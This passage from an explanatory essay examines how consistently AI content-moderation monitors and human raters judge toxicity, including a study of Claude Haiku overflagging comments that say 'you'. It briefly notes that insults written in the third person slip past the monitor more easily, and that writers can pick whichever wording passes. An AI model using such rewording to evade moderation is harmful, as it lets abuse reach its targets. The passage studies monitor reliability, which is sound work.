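Two of the researchers reviewed the posts on which Gemma and Qwen disagreed, to find out whether one model was right. For each post, they independently chose Gemma's decision, Qwen's, both or neither as the better one. Their kappa was 0.27. The same project's safety labels had reached 0.813 on the full set, so the low figure doesn't show that people can't apply Bluesky's policy. It covers only posts on which two capable models had disagreed, and it measures a choice between four options instead of a yes or no. Where one model had labelled a post "rude" and the other "safe", the two researchers preferred the same decision 40% of the time, so a gold label for those posts would depend largely on which researcher wrote it.

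## Human raters and language models when "you" becomes "they"

Pinneri and Louizos measured how often guard models change their verdicts on paraphrases, but nobody asked people to judge the same texts. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance compared how people and language models judged 1.25 million comments, depending on whether the comments contained the word "you". They also changed "you" to "they" in some of the comments and had the models relabel them.

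The comments come from Civil Comments, the archive that Xenos and colleagues also used. Crowd raters saw each comment on its own and, by majority vote, labeled 7.6% of the comments toxic. Yue and Vance gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question and definitions, and it labeled 22.3% toxic.

### Comments that say "you"

The table shows how often each labeler flagged comments that the crowd had called non-toxic. "Your", "yourself" and similar words also count as "you".

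| Labeler | Comments with no "you" | Comments with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify, a small toxicity classifier | 2.6% | 8.4% |

For the human row, Yue and Vance picked one of each comment's raters at random and compared that rater's label with the majority of the others. A single rater also flags some comments that the others consider harmless, but the number of "you"s affects this rate much less than it affects Haiku's. The human rate rises by a factor of 1.7 and Haiku's by 4.2.

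Haiku is also generally stricter than the crowd, which could exaggerate the contrast. To check this, Yue and Vance had Haiku score comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only the highest-scoring 7.5%, about the share that the crowd calls toxic. Haiku still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more "you"s 5.1 times as often as those with none. The ratio was between 3.3 and 5.0 for the six other language models they tested this way.

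Comments with many "you"s tend to be longer than other comments, and their writers are probably more often arguing with someone. The pattern held among comments of similar length, but other differences could still explain it. Yue and Vance edited the comments to isolate the effect of the word "you".

### Changing only the pronoun

The sample was 1,489 replies that were at least two levels below the start of a thread and that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic. A fixed rule replaced "you" with "they" or "them" and "your" with "their", and changed nothing else. Haiku flagged 28.4% of the original replies and 19.5% of the reworded ones.

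Some of this drop could have come from the bad English the rule sometimes produces, such as turning "I bet you're wrong" into "I bet them're wrong". So Yue and Vance also had Sonnet paraphrase each reply twice, with instructions to keep the meaning, tone and level of rudeness unchanged. One paraphrase kept "you" and the other referred to the addressee in the third person.

| Version of the replies | Haiku flags | Sonnet flags |
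|---|---|---|
| As written | 28.4% | 33.6% |
| "You" replaced by rule | 19.5% | 21.9% |
| Paraphrase that keeps "you" | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Paraphrase in the third person | 18.1% | 22.2% |

Comparing the two paraphrases separates the effect of changing the pronoun from that of ordinary rewording. Paraphrasing a reply but keeping "you" lowered Haiku's flag rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Changing to the third person as well lowered it by nearly 9 more points. Sonnet's flag rate rose slightly with ordinary rewording and fell by 12 points with the change of pronoun.

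These are net rates, so opposite label flips can cancel out, as with softened wording. The small net change therefore doesn't show that Haiku judges paraphrases consistently, and it isn't comparable with the flip rates of guard models.

For the pronoun, the published margin of error allows a rough estimate of the flips. When a labeler judges two versions of each of *n* comments, the share of verdicts that flip is approximately

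*n* × (standard error)² + (net change)²

Yue and Vance report a 95% interval of 7.0 to 10.4 points for the difference between Haiku's flag rates on the two kinds of paraphrase, which implies a standard error of about 0.87 points. The share of flips is then

1,489 × 0.0087² + 0.087² ≈ 0.12

About 12% of the verdicts differed between the two paraphrases. The net change implies that a little over 10% changed from toxic to harmless and less than 2% changed the other way. Random wavering would have produced similar numbers in both directions, though this treats the comments as independent, which is only approximately true.

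The pronoun explains only part of the difference between comments with many "you"s and comments with none. Among non-toxic comments with four or more "you"s, replacing the pronouns by rule lowered Haiku's flag rate by 12 points, but the gap in the first table is 39 points. Other features of these comments, perhaps open disagreement, seem to account for more than two thirds of the gap.

Yue and Vance also tested the reverse change on non-toxic comments that contained "they" but not "you". Changing "they" to "you" raised Haiku's flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6% on deep replies and from 17.0% to 22.1% on comments that opened a thread. This is weaker evidence that Haiku is making a mistake, because the edit can change who is being accused. If someone writes "They lie to everyone" about a company, the edited version accuses another reader of lying, and a person might reasonably find that ruder.

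The original rule can also change a comment's meaning. One comment said that the left gets confused "when you present them with facts", where "you" means anyone. After the edit, the left seems to be presenting the facts. Haiku rated the first version toxic and the second not toxic, but the edit had changed the claim as well as the pronoun.

Haiku also relies on "you" to recognize comments that really are toxic. Among comments that contained "you" and that the crowd called toxic, it flagged 74.0% as written and 65.1% after the rule changed the pronouns. Someone trying to get an insult past Haiku would therefore have somewhat better odds writing it in the third person.

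### Showing the model the parent comment

Showing Haiku the parent comment raised its flag rate on replies from 22.4% to 30.9%, whereas human raters who saw the parent comment flagged far fewer replies.

Changing the pronouns also helped less when the parent was visible. Yue and Vance looked at non-toxic replies where both the reply and its parent addressed someone. Haiku flagged 36% of these at the first level of replies and 50% at the fifth level or deeper. After the rule rewrote both comments, Haiku still flagged 30% and 41%. It must be reacting to something besides the pronouns in these exchanges, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

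### Steady when nothing changes

To check whether instability in Haiku's judgments could explain these results, Yue and Vance had the models relabel 60,668 unchanged comments in a later batch with the same settings. Only 2.4% of Haiku's verdicts changed, for a kappa of 0.93 between the two runs. Sonnet changed 2.5% of its verdicts, for a kappa of 0.94.

This repeat disagreement isn't directly comparable to the quarter of labels that people changed in the relabeling experiments, because those experiments mostly used difficult items, while the 60,668 comments are ordinary and many are plainly harmless. There is no repeat figure for the Civil Comments raters, because nobody asked them to label anything twice. The French annotator who relabeled forum comments was about as consistent as Haiku, so a careful person might do equally well on the 60,668 comments.

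Haiku's consistency is also weak evidence that people would agree with it. Its kappa with the crowd's labels was only 0.25, compared with 0.43 between a single human rater and the majority of the other raters.

Reiter and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the task, and they too found that models' labels were steady across repeated runs but sensitive to the change. Seven language models labeled the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' layout experiment three times under each of 12 task designs. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs and 0.76 between designs. Giving a model six tweets at a time instead of one lowered the share it called offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The models' stated confidence predicted whether they would repeat a label better than it predicted whether people would agree with it, so asking for it did not solve the problem.

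*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures how often verdicts flip when only the text changes, which neither of these studies does, though it covers a different kind of judgment. Four older models decided who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts described on Reddit. Small edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the 4–13% range for how often the models gave conflicting verdicts on the original text. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

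One of these retellings replaced the narrator's "I" with a third-person account, much like changing "you" to "they". However, the retellings also removed the forum's jargon, and the models received a different prompt for each format, so the point of view may not account for all of the 24.3%. The models also chose among five verdicts, so their answers could change in more ways than if they had chosen between toxic and not toxic.

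### How structured errors create a trend

An error that recurs whenever a comment says "you" can do more harm than a larger number of random errors. Researchers use toxicity labels to study whether online arguments get nastier as they go on, for example by measuring whether toxicity rises with reply depth (0 for the comment that opens a thread, 1 for a reply to it, and so on).

People say "you" more often in deep replies because they are answering someone. Among comments the crowd called non-toxic, "you" appeared in 23% of those that opened a thread and 61% of those at depth 6 or more. A labeler that overreacts to "you" will therefore make deep replies look more toxic. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 according to Haiku's.

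Yue and Vance prove that the trend a labeler reports always has two parts:

reported trend = (TPR − FPR) × human trend + structured error

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that the labeler flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. The human trend is the trend in the raters' majority labels. The structured error is the part of the reported trend caused by changes in the labeler's error rates with depth.

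If mistakes are unrelated to depth, the structured error is zero on average. The reported trend is then a shrunken version of the human one, and it has the same direction as long as the labeler flags toxic comments more often than non-toxic ones. Haiku flagged 65.1% of the toxic comments and 18.8% of the non-toxic ones, so with errors of this kind it would have reported a trend of

(0.651 − 0.188) × (−0.12) ≈ −0.06

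points per level. The rise that it did report comes from structured errors, almost all of them false positives.

Yue and Vance give an example of how easily this can happen. Suppose raters call 10% of comments toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, and each depth has the same number of comments. A labeler finds 80% of the toxic comments. It also wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at depth 0, and one percentage point more at each further depth.

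| Depth | Toxic according to raters | Flagged by the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 5% = 12.5% |
| 6 | 10% | 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 11% = 17.9% |

Toxicity rises by 0.9 points per level in the labeler's labels but does not rise in the raters' labels. The labeler's kappa with the raters is 0.58, which many researchers would accept for a task this subjective.

A second labeler might find the same 80% of toxic comments but wrongly flag 8% of the non-toxic ones at every depth. It would make the same number of mistakes as the first labeler, so its kappa would also be 0.58, but it would correctly report no trend. If toxicity rose by one point per level, this labeler would report a rise of 0.72 points per level, which is too small but in the right direction.

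Kappa can't distinguish the two labelers because it counts errors without regard to where they occur. Yue and Vance calculate that even a labeler with a kappa of 0.9 could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65 on the Civil Comments threads, assuming it flags as many comments as the crowd.

Repeating the labeling doesn't help either, since Haiku's trend changed by only 0.02 points per level when it relabeled the 60,668 comments. But when Yue and Vance changed the pronouns in all 24,116 comments in this sample that contained "you", the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's shrank by two thirds, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level.

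They also tried to fix the problem with better instructions, but these made it worse.

| Instructions to Haiku | Share of comments flagged | Gap from the crowd's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 22.2% | 1.24 |
| Told that addressing someone is not toxic in itself | 20.4% | 1.50 |
| Given eight labeled examples | 22.8% | 1.53 |
| Given time to reason before answering | 24.0% | 2.07 |

Telling Haiku not to penalize "you" made it more lenient overall, but it still flagged too many deep replies compared with other replies. The eight examples raised agreement with the crowd slightly, from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27. A developer who chose the prompt with the best agreement would therefore have made the false trend steeper.

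If a platform used Haiku as a monitor, the same errors would lead it to flag more of the harmless comments from people in long exchanges than from people who post once, even if both groups were equally polite.

### Whether "you" really is ruder

All of this assumes the crowd's labels are right. But direct insults may be more toxic, since the raters' definition of toxicity depends on whether a comment is likely to make "you" leave the discussion. Haiku could be detecting rudeness that raters miss when they see a comment alone.

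Yue and Vance offer evidence against this. Among comments that no rater had called toxic or marked as an insult, a threat or anything similar, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without "you" and 42.9% of those with four or more uses of it. Raters who saw the parent comment, and so had a better idea of whom the reply addressed, also did not report more toxicity deeper in a thread.

The pattern also appeared on other forums where raters had specifically looked for attacks on people. Among Wikipedia discussion comments that raters considered free of personal attacks, Haiku reported an attack 7.8 percentage points more often if the comment contained "you". The gap was 5.4 points for abuse on Reddit. It did not appear in conversations between people and chatbots, where "you" is common in harmless messages, though Haiku was judging toxicity there rather than attacks on people.

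This evidence makes it very unlikely that raters react to "you" as strongly as Haiku does. It is weaker evidence that the raters are right, partly because most comments had only four raters. A comment that 15% of people would call toxic has a 52% chance (0.85⁴) of getting no toxic votes from four raters. Some comments with no toxic votes are also plainly insulting. One is "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which many moderators would probably remove, and Haiku's flag on it seems reasonable. Haiku's flag on "I recommend you also read this awesome article" is much harder to defend.

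Yue and Vance list twelve short comments that Haiku flagged when they said "you" but not when they said "they", and acknowledge that most of them are curt or rude. "Clearly, they ate lead paint chips as a child" is still an insult, so whether the third-person versions deserve a different verdict depends on whether the rule in force covers only attacks on other users.

No person rated the rewritten comments, which is the main gap in the evidence. The human comparison is observational, so it shows that raters flag comments with many "you"s slightly more often than other comments, but not how the same raters would judge a comment if its pronouns changed. The instruction to preserve rudeness doesn't fill this gap, because if addressing someone directly is part of what makes a comment rude, no third-person paraphrase could fully preserve its rudeness.

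Detoxify-unbiased, a classifier trained on the raters' Civil Comments labels, gives a hint of how people might judge the rewording. Its kappa with the crowd is 0.71, far higher than Haiku's. When Yue and Vance changed "they" to "you" in non-toxic deep replies, its flag rate rose by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for Haiku. But it flagged just 0.9% of these replies before the change, and a classifier can miss distinctions that people would notice.

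Asking people directly would be better and fairly cheap. In non-toxic comments that contained "you" at least four times, replacing it with "they" cut Haiku's flag rate by about a quarter. If the change had the same proportional effect on people, a single rater's flag rate would fall from 10% to about 7.6%. An experiment that randomly showed raters one version or the other would need about 2,200 judgments of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the 20 cents per judgment that Tonneau and colleagues assumed for English, the experiment would cost about $880.

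## How much inconsistency an AI monitor can be allowed

A platform that wants to use an AI monitor has to decide how consistent the monitor's verdicts must be, even though many of the experiments on people are still missing. An obvious limit is to accept a monitor if rewording changes its verdicts no more often than people change theirs. Raters changed about 25% of their labels on difficult items after two weeks, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B had an average flip rate of 45% under paraphrase. These figures don't establish that people are more consistent, because the first measures change over time and the second measures change under rewording.

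### One scale for people and machines

Abercrombie and colleagues showed raters the same text twice, so each rater had one chance per item to change their mind. Other people had already disagreed about these items. Pinneri and Louizos gave the guard model several rewordings of each answer, any of which could produce a flip. Their 45% figure is an average across three confidence bands, not a share of all answers.

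The effect of counting sets instead of pairs can be calculated. Suppose that a person or monitor labels an item harmful with probability *p* each time, whatever the earlier labels were. If the first label is "harmful", at least one of *n* further labels will differ unless all *n* are also "harmful", which has probability *p*ⁿ. If the first label is "harmless", at least one will differ unless all the others are "harmless" too. The chance that at least one further label differs from the first is therefore

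*p*(1 − *p*ⁿ) + (1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

| Chance of labeling the item harmful | One further label | Five further labels | Ten further labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 26% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 47% | 69% |
| 0.85 | 26% | 62% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 97% | over 99% |

When *p* is 0.9, the chance that at least one further label differs from the first is 18% for one further label and 69% for ten, although the person or monitor is equally consistent in both cases. So raters who changed a quarter of their labels could have a "flip rate" of 83% if researchers asked them ten more times and counted any change.

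That 83% assumes that every item has the same *p*. If the raters were instead certain about half of the items and tossed a coin on the rest, ten repeats would produce a change on only about half of the items. Language models seem to show a milder version of this pattern. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini switched their choice of the better of two answers when the input stayed the same. Both models averaged about 14%, but the median question had a rate of only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and 8 of the 29 questions had rates above 20%.

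The formula can also be used in reverse. If Llama Guard's 45% were a true share of similar answers with ten paraphrases each, one rewording would change about 10% of verdicts. With five paraphrases each, it would change about 17%. Both are below the human 25%, but the guard and the people judged different items, so this doesn't show that the guard is steadier. Researchers could avoid the guesswork by publishing both kinds of figure. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, mainly counts questions on which any paraphrase changes the answer. For 500 questions, it also calculates the share of all pairs of paraphrases that disagree, which is much closer to what researchers measure when they ask a person twice.

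The net rewording effect is the monitor's disagreement rate on reworded text minus its disagreement rate on repeated text. Both rates must cover the same items and the same number of further judgments. Suppose a monitor has a *p* of 0.98 on unchanged text. It will change its verdict on a single repeat 4% of the time, and on at least one of ten repeats 20% of the time. If at least one of ten paraphrases changes its verdict on 45% of items, the net rewording effect is 25 percentage points. Subtracting the single-repeat rate instead would give 41 points and greatly overstate the monitor's sensitivity to wording.

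Weng and colleagues used this kind of subtraction when they reworded safety policies, and they decided in advance that an effect above 5 percentage points would matter in practice. Their main sample of 300 items gave them a better than 85% chance of detecting an effect that size. A 5-point limit would be generous for a working monitor, since it would allow 50,000 extra changed verdicts per million.

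There are hardly any human figures to compare with a monitor's inconsistency on reworded content. The closest comes from the small study of translated hate speech, which found a net effect of minus 4.6 points. We can't hold a monitor to the human standard until someone measures how much rewording changes human moderators' judgments.

### What 0.667 and 0.80 were meant for

A fixed cut-off might remove the need for a human comparison. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of text-analysis software, gives the cut-offs that Klaus Krippendorff recommended in 2019 for alpha, his measure of agreement. Researchers should reject data with an alpha below 0.667, and in most cases they can consider data reliable at 0.800 or above. The guide advises stricter criteria when a result could put someone's life at risk.

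These numbers come from content analysis, in which researchers hand-code material such as newspaper articles and look for relationships between the codes. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace the 0.8 to Krippendorff's observation in 1980 that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below that level. He assumed that coders' disagreements were random, and he advised researchers to check whether they were.

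Reidsma and Carletta simulated how labeling errors affect a classifier trained on the labels. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added errors, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. When the errors were random, the network matched the correct labels better than the faulty ones, because the errors contained no pattern for it to learn. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. When label reliability was low, the network scored well on test labels with the same fault, so its accuracy looked higher than it was. If the items' features were only weakly related to the correct labels, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

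In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) tie the minimum reliability to the purpose of the data, which must be reliable enough that the remaining error is "still tolerable" for the analysis that follows. In their example, five people judged from 40 newspaper articles how competitive a political challenger was, with an alpha of 0.76. They calculated about a 1% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and about a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. The labels would therefore be good enough for a study that requires an alpha of 0.70, but not for one that requires 0.80.

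The same alpha cut-off also allows very different numbers of changed verdicts, because alpha, like kappa, depends on how common each label is. An alpha of 0.80 between two runs of a monitor means the runs disagree on about 10% of messages when the monitor flags half of them, but on only 0.8% when it flags 2%.

Human labels of harmful content rarely reach these cut-offs. For example, three trained native speakers labeling hate speech on Twitter reached an agreement score of 0.50. Claude Haiku 5.5 would easily pass on repeat labels, with a kappa of 0.93 between two runs, but its kappa with the crowd's labels was only 0.25. The 0.93 should count for less, because agreement with one's own earlier labels is the weakest evidence of reliability, according to Krippendorff in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*. Agreement between independent coders is stronger, and agreement with a trusted standard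 is the strongest, though such a standard rarely exists.

### Matching one more rater

If a platform would otherwise hire another rater, it seems reasonable to accept a model that agrees with the existing raters as well as the new person would. This standard accounts for the difficulty of the task, since matching 75% of raters' labels may be poor for spam but very good for sarcasm.

The simplest approach is to compare a model's kappa with people to the kappa between people. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behavior in AI systems, six people each checked 30 model answers for violations of a written rule. The model that labels the benchmark agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of people who had checked the same answers agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The agreement rates are close, but they come from only 180 and 90 comparisons, so the difference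 between them is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tests models that grade the accuracy of answers, counts a model as human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the average between people, which was 0.80.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test that needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items. Researchers leave out each rater in turn and check, for each item, whether the model or that rater is closer to the other raters' labels. A tie counts for both. Because people cost more, the test lets the model trail the rater by a set margin and still win. Suppose the model did at least as well as the rater on 88% of items, and the rater did at least as well as the model on 92%. The model would be 4 points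 behind, but with a margin of 10 points it could still win given enough items. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters in this way. On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

Their test requires the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens in crowd work. In November, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) published *AltRA-Test*, which drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most 10%. If people reach an alpha of 0.60, disagreement can rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so the mixed group's alpha can fall to 0.56, with some allowance for chance.

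When told to reason before answering, the models passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. They passed in 95 when Omar and colleagues chose the best prompting method for each. The results depended heavily on the task, with all the models passing on a dataset of restaurant reviews and none on Measuring-Hate-Speech. On DICES-350, where people judge the safety of chatbot conversations, people reached an alpha of only 0.20, and ten of the eleven models lowered it.

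The test picked out good labelers on a set of images with known correct answers. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Comments have no such answer key, so comparing the model with people is a weak safeguard where people are least consistent. The test permits a larger loss when raters agree less, and in simulations a model that labeled at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. They also acknowledge that any test based on human labels has trouble with biases that people and the model share.

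A more basic problem is that these tests present each item in only one wording, so a monitor could pass and still reverse its verdict on a paraphrase. Researchers could fix this by having different raters label a reworded copy of each item and requiring the monitor to pass on both versions. Even then, an average could hide structured errors such as Haiku's reaction to "you", so researchers would also need to break down the results by features of the text.

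### Matching a panel

Since a single rater's label depends partly on chance, a platform might prefer to compare its monitor with the combined judgment of several people. The monitor's score would then no longer drop when it disagreed with one person's mistake, or rise when it repeated that mistake.

*M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, uses this approach. Three people and three models scored the same translations, and the models' average score correlated with the people's average at 0.78. The benchmark's authors consider that at least as good as the agreement among people, which was about 0.71 for a typical pair. But averages contain less noise than individual scores, so they should correlate more strongly. A standard formula, due to Spearman and Brown, predicts how strongly the average of three people would correlate with the average of three others:

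(3 × 0.71) / (1 + 2 × 0.71) ≈ 0.88

By that measure, the models' 0.78 is clearly below what a second panel of people would probably achieve. A fair test has to compare the monitor with a panel in the same way it compares a person or another panel with that panel.

A standard for an AI monitor can also be too strict to call human performance. If each rater flags a comment with probability 0.85, one rater will match the majority of three others only about 81% of the time. A platform might have good reasons to require its monitor to match 95% of panel verdicts on comments like this, but no individual moderator could meet that requirement.

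The argument against panels is that a majority vote treats a 3–2 split as a settled answer. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes a dataset in which five people rated each chatbot reply. All five gave the same rating on only about a quarter of the replies. A model that judged the replies in yes-or-no form matched the people on 93% of these unanimous cases. Its performance dropped as the people agreed less. When people are almost evenly divided, a mismatch with the majority is weak evidence about the monitor's quality.

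A platform could set a strict pass mark for the monitor on comments where the panel is nearly unanimous, and report its results on other comments separately. The score would then not depend on close votes that could have gone either way. This would not help with insults that the whole panel overlooks, because a monitor that correctly flagged them would be marked wrong.

### Steadier than people

Neither standard accounts for how many decisions one monitor makes. Suppose 1,000 people post a harmless comment containing the same phrase, and the comments are split among 100 moderators who each have a 5% chance of misreading the phrase whenever they see it. The moderators will remove about 50 comments. Now suppose one monitor handles all 1,000, and there is a 5% chance that it has learned to treat the phrase as abuse. The expected number of removals is still 50, but the monitor will remove either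 none of the comments or all of them. Anyone who posts the phrase again will get the same result. A platform could therefore reasonably require a monitor to be less sensitive to wording than any one moderator.

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of one algorithm for every decision in a field. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organization that uses it and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgments would, because its failures are correlated. Choosing a more accurate model doesn't remove the problem, since several models can be equally accurate and disagree about individual cases. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found such disagreement among moderation models and reports that the arbitrary decisions were unevenly spread across the groups that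 posts were about. The harmless posts a platform removes can therefore depend on which of several equally accurate models it chose.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics often exaggerate the danger of relying on the same algorithm. They mostly discuss hiring, where the worry is that if every firm uses one algorithm, a person it ranks low will be shut out everywhere. They reply that the number of jobs is the same either way, so the same number of people will be left without one. A runner-up at the first firm may also be the top remaining candidate at the next.

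That defense applies poorly to moderation. Hedden and Raghavan grant that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, an applicant would have a better chance with many different algorithms than with one. They set the case aside because it implies that using different algorithms creates extra jobs. But an AI monitor uses a threshold, and a platform has no fixed number of places for comments, so removing one harmless comment doesn't make room for another.

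Hedden and Raghavan make two other points that do apply. The first is that a single algorithm makes bias easier to find and correct, because every outcome can be traced to it. Yue and Vance discovered Haiku's reaction to "you" by editing comments and rerunning the model, which would be much harder with thousands of moderators. The second is that an ensemble, which combines many algorithms into one, can do at least as well as using them separately, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether it is practical. For a platform, this would mean letting several monitors vote, which would help only if the monitors had different quirks.

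A monitor can become more consistent without judging any better. This happened to guard models when training toward a mean score pushed their verdicts toward "safe". A test of consistency therefore needs some edits that *should* change the verdict. Weng and colleagues included such a check by switching from a strict policy to a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all in the expected direction, so the models were at least responding to the policy. A similar check for messages would pair "You are too stupid to vote" with "You are too young to vote". A monitor that gives both the same verdict has missed a one-word change that should matter.

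### Limits set by the cost of mistakes

A platform could base the limit on how much harm an unstable verdict does instead of on how people perform. Suppose it decides that leaving up a harmful message is nine times as bad as removing a harmless one. If a message has probability *q* of being harmful, the expected harm is 9*q* from leaving it up and 1 − *q* from removing it. The platform should remove the message when *q* is above 0.10, where the two are equal.

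| Chance that the message is harmful | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 12% | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 8.10 | 0.10 | 8.00 |

The last column shows the difference between the two costs, which is small near the threshold because neither choice is much better than the other. A monitor that flips on a message with a 12% chance of being harmful does little damage on average, and 40 times as much if the chance is 90%. This gives a reason to be strict about flips in clear cases and lenient in doubtful ones, which a comparison with average human consistency does not. Weng and colleagues similarly treat flips on clear cases under equivalent policies as failures but accept some instability on ambiguous ones.

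A monitor's average accuracy across wordings is the wrong measure when writers can choose their words, because someone who wants to get a harmful message through will use whichever version passes.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to choose the nine-to-one ratio. A miss harms the target of a threat and a false alarm harms the author of a harmless post, but the platform sets the ratio and may care more about its advertisers than about either person. With a ratio of one to one, the message with a 12% chance of being harmful would clearly stay up. The calculation also ignores unfairness that many users would complain about. If two people post nearly the same comment and only one comment is removed, the inconsistency may do little harm on average but still be unfair. Estimating *q* also requires reliable labels, and inconsistent human judgments make those labels less reliable.

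Even so, the platform has to choose some ratio, since every decision threshold implies one. Stating it openly would let outsiders argue about it.

### A budget for a million messages

A hypothetical platform handles 1,000,000 messages a day. Its monitor is uncertain about 2% of them, and a single rewording changes its verdict on those half the time. For the other 98%, a rewording changes the verdict 0.3% of the time.

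| | Messages | Verdicts that flip | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| All others | 980,000 | 0.3% | 2,940 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 12,940 |

The overall flip rate of 1.3% doesn't describe either group, because more than three quarters of the flips come from 2% of the messages. Sending those 20,000 messages to human reviewers would leave 2,940 machine flips but add the reviewers' own inconsistency. Nobody knows how often rewording changes moderators' decisions, so the next table uses repeat disagreement as a minimum.

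| Who decides the uncertain messages | Changed decisions among them | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor | 10,000 | 12,940 |
| One person, who leans one way 85% of the time | 5,100 | 8,040 |
| A panel of three such people | 2,280 | 5,220 |
| People who find them as uncertain as the monitor does | 10,000 | 12,940 |

At 20 cents per judgment, one reviewer per message would cost $4,000 a day and a panel of three would cost $12,000. This review may add little consistency if people also find the monitor's uncertain messages hard to judge. The study of chatbot replies suggests that they often will, since the model did worst where the five raters disagreed. In that case, reviewers will help mainly when they have information the monitor lacks, such as the rest of the thread.

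The platform also has to find the uncertain messages. If the monitor's scores identify only 80% of them, the remaining 4,000 will add another 2,000 machine flips. Scores can miss uncertain messages, because Pinneri and Louizos found many flips among answers that guard models had confidently scored as unsafe.

With the costs above, the 10,000 flips on uncertain messages may matter less than the 2,940 flips on the other messages. If each uncertain message has a 12% chance of being harmful, the wrong choice costs 0.20 on average, so the 10,000 flips cost about 2,000 in total. Most of the other messages are plainly harmless, and wrongly removing one costs about 1, so the 2,940 flips cost about 2,900. Each flip on a plainly harmful message raises that second total by about eight. Sending only the uncertain messages for human review would not reduce it.

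Flips in clear cases are also the hardest to measure, because they are rare. According to Omar and colleagues, about 100 items are often enough to test whether a model can replace a rater. But if a monitor showed no flips on 1,000 clear messages, its true flip rate could still be as high as 0.3%, using the usual 95% limit of three divided by the number of trials. To show that the rate was below 0.03%, or fewer than 300 flips a day on this platform, the test would need about 10,000 clear messages with no flips. Rewording that many messages and running a monitor on them costs little, but having people confirm that each pair means the same thing would cost about $2,000, at 20 cents a judgment.
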